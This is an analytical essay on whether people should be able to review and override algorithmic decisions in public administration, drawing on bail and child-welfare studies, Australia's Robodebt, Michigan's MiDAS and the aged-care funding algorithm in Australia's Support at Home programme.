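Workers resisted many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The workers were not just being cautious, since the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and for 15% of the others.

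Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The 66% includes the mislabelled reports, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and incorrectly labelled reports was somewhat wider than nine points. Below the highest scores, workers treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

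The workers were equipped to disagree with the score because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well.

However, the workers apparently compensated for individual wrong scores without realising that the tool was faulty. The tool did not display the data behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if it had shown this data, but might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

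The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, because it investigated as many as its resources allowed. The tool's scores changed which families the county investigated.

### Bail judges who depart from an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a much less favourable result. It studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention at 6. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

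A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient or because she thinks it has misjudged someone. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 (17.5%) miss court or are arrested again. Suppose also that if the algorithm had released the 80 people with the lowest risk scores, only 12 (15%) would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge's choice of whom to release therefore added 2.5 percentage points, which leniency cannot explain because both released 80 people.

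Nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group. The researchers estimated misconduct for the whole group by plotting misconduct against release rates across the judges and extending the line to a release rate of 100%.

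By this measure, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random.

The researchers also estimated that if the city had released every defendant, 14.7% would have missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with 15.9% of those it did release. This suggests that the defendants the judges detained were no riskier than the ones they released, although the estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. By the same estimate, releasing everyone would have raised the number of incidents from about 13 to nearly 15 for every 100 people charged, because the city had released only 83% of defendants.

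The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that was not available to the algorithm. They did not override the algorithm more often, and they used the facts available to it in much the same way as the others. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

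The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about extra information suggestive because the sample of judges is small. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which people given algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

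Limiting overrides to the best judges would be difficult because it is hard to tell who they are. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted performance, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the individual results were too imprecise to classify most judges reliably.

### Why the two results differ

The call workers had important information that the faulty score lacked, and they often used it well. The bail judges also had some extra information, but most of them used it badly. The judges also faced a harder comparison, because the researchers measured them against a working algorithm. The Allegheny study shows that workers could resist a faulty score, but it doesn't show that they would have outperformed a correct one. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21% after the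 county introduced the tool, even though the tool was faulty.

The value of human review also depends on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish questions whose answers someone could in principle find out now from predictions about what people will do. A caseworker can find out with a phone call whether a claimant's employer paid arrears last month. The bail results concern predictions, so they are a weak reason to abolish that call and a much stronger reason to doubt an official who overrides a risk score on instinct.

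Undue hardship fits neither category well. A caseworker can verify a claimant's rent and debts, but no later event will show whether her hardship was "undue". The bail study could measure judges' skill because the law gave them one narrow aim, and court records showed whether released defendants met it. Nobody can measure a caseworker's skill at applying a standard like undue hardship in the same way.

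### When overrides are scarce

Both studies treat each override as a separate choice, but agencies often limit how many overrides staff can make. A caseworker may have few housing places to give out, or a supervisor who tolerates only so many exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period. The standard policy gives each place to the neediest household. Sometimes another household would benefit more, and the caseworker can use an override to give it the place instead.

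A reviewer should use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it for later. Suppose a caseworker has one override and two weeks left, and each week there is an even chance that an override would help. If it helps, the gain is between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. Saving the override for the second week is worth half of 10, or 5, which is less than any gain she could get in the first week, so she should use it at the first opportunity.

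If the gain is instead usually 2 but is 82 one time in ten, the average is still 10 and saving the override is still worth 5, but the caseworker should now pass up an ordinary case and wait for an exceptional one. Multiplying every gain by a hundred doesn't change her choice, because the value of waiting rises by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions and any number of periods and overrides. How often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution, particularly on how common very large gains are.

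The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers had no scoring formula to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on the placements and counted any placement that differed from its prediction as an override. Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction when more transitional places had recently become free. An increase of 4.4 departures from transitional housing in the previous week was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override.

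This fits the model, but also the simpler idea that people use places when places are available. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, possibly because caseworkers use them early in the week, or simply because difficult cases build up over the weekend.

The model assumes the caseworker knows how much an override would help. The bail study suggests that many officials do not, in which case a limit prevents some harmful overrides as well as some helpful ones. The St. Louis analysis does not measure whether households did better after an override, so it cannot show whether those caseworkers were more like the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm or the 90% who did not.

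## Removing the human check before a penalty or debt

The bail study gives agencies little reason to remove staff who establish facts, such as how much someone earned and when. Australia and Michigan automated that kind of work in the 2010s, and YouTube cut much of its human review for part of 2020.

### How Australian officers checked incomes

Australia calculates social security payments by the fortnight, so recipients who work report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office holds yearly totals from employers. Centrelink, the part of the Department of Human Services (DHS) that made the payments, compared the two sets of figures and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Some arose because people had under-reported their income, and others because an employer had given the wrong dates.

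Glenn (2017), as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that DHS then picked about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies each year and gave them to compliance officers. An officer first asked the person for payslips. If the person could not supply them, the officer usually used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. If that failed too, the officer could spread the person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, but only after attempting "every possible means" of finding the real figures. According to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office, the department warned in its own guidelines that averaging could make a debt too large or too small.

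This left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, some of which presumably involved real overpayments. In early 2015, DHS proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. It could do this because it decided to calculate debts from averaged tax data whenever the person did not provide fortnightly figures. Meers and colleagues call this decision fundamental to the system's scale, since officers no longer had to chase payroll records.

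The scheme that the press later named Robodebt started in July 2015 with a manual stage. Officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies, but they stopped contacting employers and averaged the income by hand if the person did not respond. From September 2016, software did this at full scale. It sent the person a letter giving 21 days to go online, sent a reminder, and then averaged the income and issued the debt. DHS officers used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year. The department planned about 783,000 of the new reviews for 2016–17, 39 times as many, and was soon sending some 20,000 letters a week.

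### One averaged debt

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real Australian rules were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit.

A worker's employer tells the tax office that she earned 26,000 but forgets to give the date she left the job. The software divides 26,000 by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned 1,000 a fortnight all year.

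| In each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 500 | 50 |
| Benefit paid | 500 | 500 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 450 |

The software calculates an overpayment of 5,850 over 13 fortnights. DHS could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to 6,435. The woman owes nothing, because all her wages came before her claim. An officer working under the old process would have seen this in the payroll records.

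A correct leaving date would have prevented the error in her case, because the software averaged income over the period of employment. A correct date would not have helped a casual worker who remained employed all year but had shifts in only some fortnights.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose a man claims all year and conceals wages of 2,600 from a single fortnight, so that he is overpaid by 500. Averaged over the year, those wages come to 100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software finds no debt.

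### Moving the burden of proof

Before 2015, DHS normally had to find out what someone had earned in each fortnight before it could claim a debt. Under Robodebt, it inferred the debt from a yearly total, and the recipient had to disprove it. Recipients might need payslips from six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. They also had no legal power to make former employers answer them, and some employers had closed.

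Many people did not know they had anything to disprove. Until January 2017, DHS's letter asked them to "confirm" their income and left out the telephone number of the team that could help. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S had claimed benefits only when he had no shifts. He confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct, and the software averaged it and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. After he disputed the debt and supplied more details of his income, DHS reduced it to zero. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out how to enter them. Her debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 after a specialist looked at the payslips.

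These people had complained to the Ombudsman, so their cases are probably worse than average. But DHS had evidence from its own 2015 pilot that most people would not correct the figures. Only 40% of those who received the first letter got in touch, and half of those who did went ahead with the tax data, so only about one person in five offered anything different.

Human involvement did not always help. Ms H had left her job in November 2010, before she claimed benefits, but the tax data showed her working there all year. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided she had worked the full year, and a debt collector then demanded A$5,874.53. DHS eventually cancelled the whole debt.

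### How many of the debts were wrong?

Critics at the time often said Robodebt had a 20% error rate. This figure was the share of people who received a letter, explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing. Glenn rejected it as an error rate. He noted that the share had been similar under the manual process and thought it reasonable for DHS to ask people for an explanation.

The similarity is less reassuring than it looks because officers had investigated only the riskiest discrepancies. The software also went through the rest, so a larger share of people should have turned out to owe nothing. If the share did not rise, one likely reason is that many people who owed nothing never answered and ended up with a debt. Glenn also found that DHS had not modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

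In 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia declared in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that a debt was invalid if DHS had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but DHS had not established that they were.

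The harm went beyond money. Ms C, whose debt fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55 after a manual reassessment, told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach wrote that many deaths connected to these debts had been documented. He approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

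### Three years of warnings

Recipients and whistleblowers took the problem to journalists in late 2016, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to a Senate inquiry. Complaints to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. DHS paused the system that month to improve it.

In the Ombudsman's investigation, Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate based on the information DHS had when it made each decision. He concentrated on the letters, the website and the help available. DHS adopted many of his suggested improvements and continued averaging, which the investigation could have ended.

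He had not received all the relevant information. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

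Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in many decisions. A recipient who won there could clear her own debt, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. It did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with social security law.

In 2021, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) uncovered new evidence. In 2026, Justice Beach said the lack of a legal basis had "certainly" become clear by 2017, more than two years before the government stopped the scheme.

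### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to make a more serious accusation. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. To find that a claimant had committed fraud, the agency had to establish that she had been overpaid and had intended to cheat. A program can find signs of overpayment by comparing her claims with her employer's wage reports, but those figures do not show intent.

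MiDAS decided some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. In August 2015, the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and left the decision to trained staff. In late 2016, it re-examined 22,427 of the old cases with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the widely quoted 93% error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the result led Sander Levin, a member of Congress, to demand a review of all 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged.

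The 93% figure covers only fraud findings that MiDAS made without staff. Some of the claimants in that 93% may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. The state auditor had published a similar-looking number earlier in 2016, but it covered only appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings survived in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal tend to have better cases, so the appeal results are weaker evidence about the other fraud findings.

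The agency finished its full review in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

| | Decided by MiDAS alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

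Fraud findings were about half as likely to be wrong when an investigator was involved. Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of cases MiDAS referred. The error rate with investigators was still very high, and an earlier breakdown helps explain why.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5%. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaging. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency had spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits. His wages average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so he appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

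The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were reluctant to do. Some reversals therefore mean only that the agency could not prove its accusation. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the cases reviewed. They included cases where the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and others where it already had information that had arrived after the decision.

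The fully automatic cases probably failed mainly because no person judged intent, whereas the cases that investigators handled failed mainly because of the averaging rule. By the agency's account, most of the people whose findings it reversed in the full review had received money they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had decided more than three-quarters of the reversed cases alone.

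The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state settled a class action for $20 million, and it has since replaced MiDAS.

### YouTube with fewer moderators

YouTube's software normally finds videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of these videos each quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company could either remove only the videos that the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove videos without review. It let the software remove them, knowing this would take down some videos that broke no rules.

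YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. The lack of reviewers explains only part of the increase. YouTube also pointed to people stuck at home making more videos, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*.

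Appeals of YouTube's video removals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that 161,000 videos were reinstated, about four times the previous quarter's number.

The error rate is unknown. Only 1.4% of removed videos were reinstated, but the owners of about 97% never appealed. The 50% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all removals either, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Still, the higher success rate suggests that the software was removing more videos that broke no rules, particularly as appeals also rose.

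YouTube limited the damage in ways that DHS did not. It mostly avoided giving creators a strike, its formal penalty, for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra resources to appeals. DHS automatically added the 10% recovery fee to the debts of people who had not responded. Previously, officers had decided whether each person had a reasonable excuse. A wrongly removed video is also usually easier to correct than a wrong debt that has reached a collection agency.

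Facebook also sent many moderators home, but its shortage of reviewers led to less enforcement. When a company loses its reviewers, it has to decide whether a flagged post stays up or comes down until someone can look at it. The two companies' results differed because they handled this differently.

This was an emergency measure, and YouTube said in August 2020 that it was sending reviewers back to the most important areas as they returned to work. Since then, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, human reviewers have checked user-flagged videos at all hours, and most creators whose videos they remove can appeal. Software still does much of the detection, as it did before the pandemic.

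### What a human check would have prevented

The Royal Commission concluded that the automation used at the start of Robodebt, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", a finding the Commonwealth Ombudsman quoted when investigating the job seekers' cancelled payments. For example, an officer who asked Mr S about his shifts, or wrote to his employers while they were still in business, could have found that he owed nothing before DHS sent him a bill.

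A human check cannot make an unlawful policy lawful, because an official who follows an unlawful instruction makes an unlawful decision, however carefully they read the file. In Robodebt's first year, officers handled all 100,000 cases and still averaged people's incomes. *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the inquiry's outcomes, counts that manual programme as part of the scheme. Michigan's investigators also left the averaging rule in place.

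But this reply treats all human checks as the same. Before 2015, Australian officers were also allowed to average income, and a debt they calculated that way with no other evidence would presumably have had the same legal defect. They seldom needed to, because their main job was to find the real figures. DHS first stopped giving officers that job, then removed the officers from the process. In the manual year between those changes, people who answered the letter at least spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right income. Glenn thought DHS had undervalued this when it moved the process online.

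Finding the real figures also limited the number of debts because it took time. At 20,000 investigations a year, DHS would have needed almost 22 years to reach 433,000 people. Once officers stopped collecting payroll records, they completed 100,000 cases in a year, a rate that would have cut the time to a little over four years. Much of the protection had come from the slow work of establishing the facts, and DHS lost that protection while people were still handling every case.

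Managers and officials were responsible for much of the remaining harm. The averaging rule would have done far less damage if Cabinet had known about the legal advice in 2015, or if the government had stopped in early 2017. Better software could not have fixed that, and more caseworkers would have helped only if somebody senior had listened to them. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations reflect this. Only two come from its chapter on automated decision-making. They call for a consistent legal framework, with published business rules and a clear route to review, and for a body to audit automated decisions. Thirteen concern government lawyers and how agencies handle legal advice. Others ask Services Australia, the successor to DHS, to consult frontline staff about new programmes, respond to their feedback, and have its senior executives spend time in frontline jobs.

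## Removing the power to override: aged care assessment in Australia

On 1 November 2025, a little over two years after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, the Australian government opened Support at Home, a programme that pays for help such as cleaning, cooking and gardening so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor still talks to each applicant, but an algorithm then sets the amount of funding, and neither the assessor nor the official who issues the decision can change that amount.

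### How the tool sets a funding level

Assessors work through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can assess people for home support, while clinical assessors can carry out comprehensive assessments. The questionnaire includes eleven established clinical tests, which the assessor uses as needed. An assessment can take three hours if someone has complex needs, and about 24% of all assessments are done by phone, according to Senate evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

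Two algorithms process the answers. One sets the person's level of funding, and the other sets her priority in the queue for it. The funding algorithm uses three kinds of information: what the person can do, how well her existing help meets her needs, and "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities.

The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person assessed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

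Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithms do not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. A fact that fits none of the scored questions can therefore influence how a person spends her funding but not how much she gets.

### How the override disappeared

The government began prototyping the IAT in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments. Julia Atkinson, an official who runs home support operations, told senators that assessors could override the IAT's result during the trial period.

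Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data from the national trial in a paper that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The firm mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25, and thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would inform how much final responsibility people kept. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

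Greg Pugh, Atkinson's superior, told the Senate inquiry that the decision to use an algorithm went through the normal 2024–25 budget process. He said the decision to remove the override was "made by government", which does not identify the ministers responsible or the advice they had. The Medical Republic dates the override decision to the lead-up to the same budget, about eighteen months before Support at Home opened.

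The department's instructions to assessors came much later, on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch. It issued a revised manual that allowed overrides only for short-term help and residential care. Assessors were not to change anyone's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. Earlier guidance had evidently allowed overrides in more circumstances, because officials described the permitted circumstances as "now limited" in talking points they prepared for calls to assessment organisations.

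The talking points gave two reasons for the limit: officials wanted consistent and equitable outcomes, and they had legal guidance that assessors had no choice. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level, and the department reads it as allowing only the level the algorithm assigns. This explains why officials could not permit overrides on launch day, but it does not justify the policy, because the government itself had made the Rules.

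Emails from that month show that officials were still working out the details two weeks before the launch. On 19 October, one official wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", presumably meaning nobody had the legal power to depart from the algorithm. The same official noted that the Rules set out only the first two kinds of information. The equations for the compounding factors are not in the Rules, so the weight of each factor is an implementation choice, even though the result binds every assessor.

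With the job seekers' cancelled payments, Parliament had created a discretion, but the software gave officers no way to use it. The aged care software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason, but the law has removed the discretion for ongoing home support. The department said it would monitor how assessors used the function and raise any improper use with the organisations that employ them.

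Officials also prepared answers to likely questions, including whether the algorithm would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The suggested answer to that question listed the three kinds of information but did not mention hardship.

### The government's case

Pugh told senators that "the old system wasn't working". Under the previous programme, he said, people with similar clinical needs received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited the A$4 billion in unspent funds that recipients had accumulated as a sign that some had more funding than they needed.

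Some of the gap between jurisdictions may reflect older or sicker applicants, because Pugh's figures do not adjust for differences in need, but that is unlikely to explain a rate more than twice as high. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people also leave funding unspent when they cannot find a provider. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity when an MP challenged him about a A$1.4 billion government underspend, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

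The department has also stressed that aged care funding is limited. In June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help approved for them. If an assessor gives one person more than she needs, somebody else may wait longer.

Officials responded to the complaint about lost judgement by saying that assessors use their judgement when they complete the questionnaire. Atkinson described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers represent the person accurately. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a decision-maker was if they could not change the result.

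Atkinson's answer also weakens the claim about consistency, because two assessors can answer the questions about the same person differently, as nurses could in Arkansas. Removing the power to override the result eliminates only the variation that arises after the questionnaire is complete, and Pugh's figures do not show how much of the old variation arose then.

### Objections from people close to the system

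Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because assessors cannot depart from a result they disagree with. The comparison is weaker on legality than on the loss of human judgement, because the Aged Care Rules authorise the algorithm, whereas Robodebt's averaging had no legal authority.

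A more technical objection is that nobody has shown the funding levels are right. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record what care they need, and then check whether those who received that care did well. The article found no public evidence that the government had done this. Instead, experts estimated from a person's answers how much support she would need. Experts can disagree about that, and the tool adds to the uncertainty by combining eleven clinical tests, each with its own error rate. The article also warns that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, particularly for cognitive, safety and complex care needs.

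Accounts of the testing seem to conflict. The department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. Aged Care Guide says it emerged at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. Both may be accurate, because the department could have used the assessments to build or adjust the algorithm without letting the finished version set funding for a group of people and checking whether they got enough care.

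The trial data also had gaps. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. They used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3% of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

### Complaints, reviews and a workaround

A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. When Pugh gave evidence, the department had received about 800 requests since November 2025. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 (13%). The Older Persons Advocacy Network, a charity that helps people with such disputes, reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months.

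Aged Care Guide reports a larger set of outcomes, which looks quite different. Reviewers varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or altered. As with the appeals in Michigan, neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm. If the Rules also bind reviewers, the changes must have come mostly from correcting the answers, so they are little evidence of whether the algorithm treats correct answers properly.

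The department made such corrections easier in mid-2026. Until then, an assessor could not edit an assessment after finalising it. From 29 June, according to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, the assessment delegate (the official who issues the decision) could send an assessment back for amendment and see both the original and the revised result. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" that created extra inefficiencies.

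Asking an assessor to recheck the answers should help when the assessor has forgotten something or made a typing error. But a delegate who believes that level 3 is wrong can also ask for a recheck because she cannot change the level herself, and an assessor who agrees with her may be tempted to choose answers that produce level 4. Caseworkers in Colorado entered fictitious data for much the same reason. An openly recorded override would leave a more accurate record, which would also be more useful to anyone trying to improve the algorithm.

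In July 2026, the government announced an escalation route for assessors to refer results they consider wrong to the department. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, had already introduced a bill that would go further by letting assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment and require notices to explain how the tool was used. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

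### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), MND Australia welcomed the investigation on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, but warned that an inquiry into complaints could fail to examine the algorithm itself.

Ombudsman Iain Anderson published his report on 26 October. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find an adequate explanation of how answers led to results. He also found that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

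Anderson said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who wrote about the missing equations had told colleagues that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was right that someone with the equations can trace a result, but applicants did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson was not yet sure that outside experts could use this information to reproduce results.

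He also rejected much of the reassurance drawn from the trials, because they had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he found the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's defence, which relies on skilled assessors entering good answers.

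Anderson said the department had not understood "what legal framework it was meant to create", in remarks quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The emails from October 2025 are consistent with his criticism.

The investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. Orange City Life's article describes many of the outcomes as inappropriate, a claim the investigation could not support. According to SocialMag (2026), one family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait despite considerable needs. A case like this is a good reason to check the priority algorithm, but it can't show how common the problem is.

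Anderson recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Ministers said they would consider the report carefully.

The Senate committee examining Support at Home reached a similar conclusion in November. One of the 19 recommendations in its interim report was to change the law immediately so that people could intervene at the point of assessment. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their position until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027.

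Ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

### Three ways to let staff disagree

The Ombudsman and the committee want someone involved in the assessment to be able to change the result, while the government prefers to send disputed cases to its own department. Suppose assessors carry out 200,000 assessments a year and think the algorithm is wrong in 5% of them, or 10,000 cases.

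Under a free override, the assessor can choose a different level from the algorithm's. The person being assessed gets a decision at once, and the override takes almost no staff time. Differences between regions could return, although the department could now measure them by comparing each assessor's choices with the algorithm's results.

The main cost of overrides is funding. The eight levels are on average A$9,625 apart, so if every override raised someone by one level, the programme would owe another A$96 million a year. An official preparing a budget might well see this as a reason to forbid overrides, but if the assessors are right, forbidding them deprives older people of that A$96 million. An unrestricted override leaves no record that could be used to check who is right.

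The department could require assessors to record a reason for each override while still letting them change the level on the spot. If each explanation took 15 minutes, the total would be 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time staff. The department would also need people to read the explanations and look for patterns, since otherwise they would be of no use. If assessors kept raising the level for people with motor neurone disease because the questions didn't capture how fast the illness progresses, the department could correct the algorithm for everyone with the disease, and patients would be treated more consistently as a result.

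Recorded reasons can turn into stock phrases, as one complaint about the American disability software suggests. Assessors may also stop overriding if their employer's contract appears to depend on it. The Australian software already asks for a reason, so the government could adopt this design mainly by changing the Rules.

Referral to a central office protects consistency best, because a small team can agree on an approach and learn from its decisions. If each case took half a day, 10,000 cases would need about 23 full-time reviewers. That expense is small compared with the A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts that the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes.

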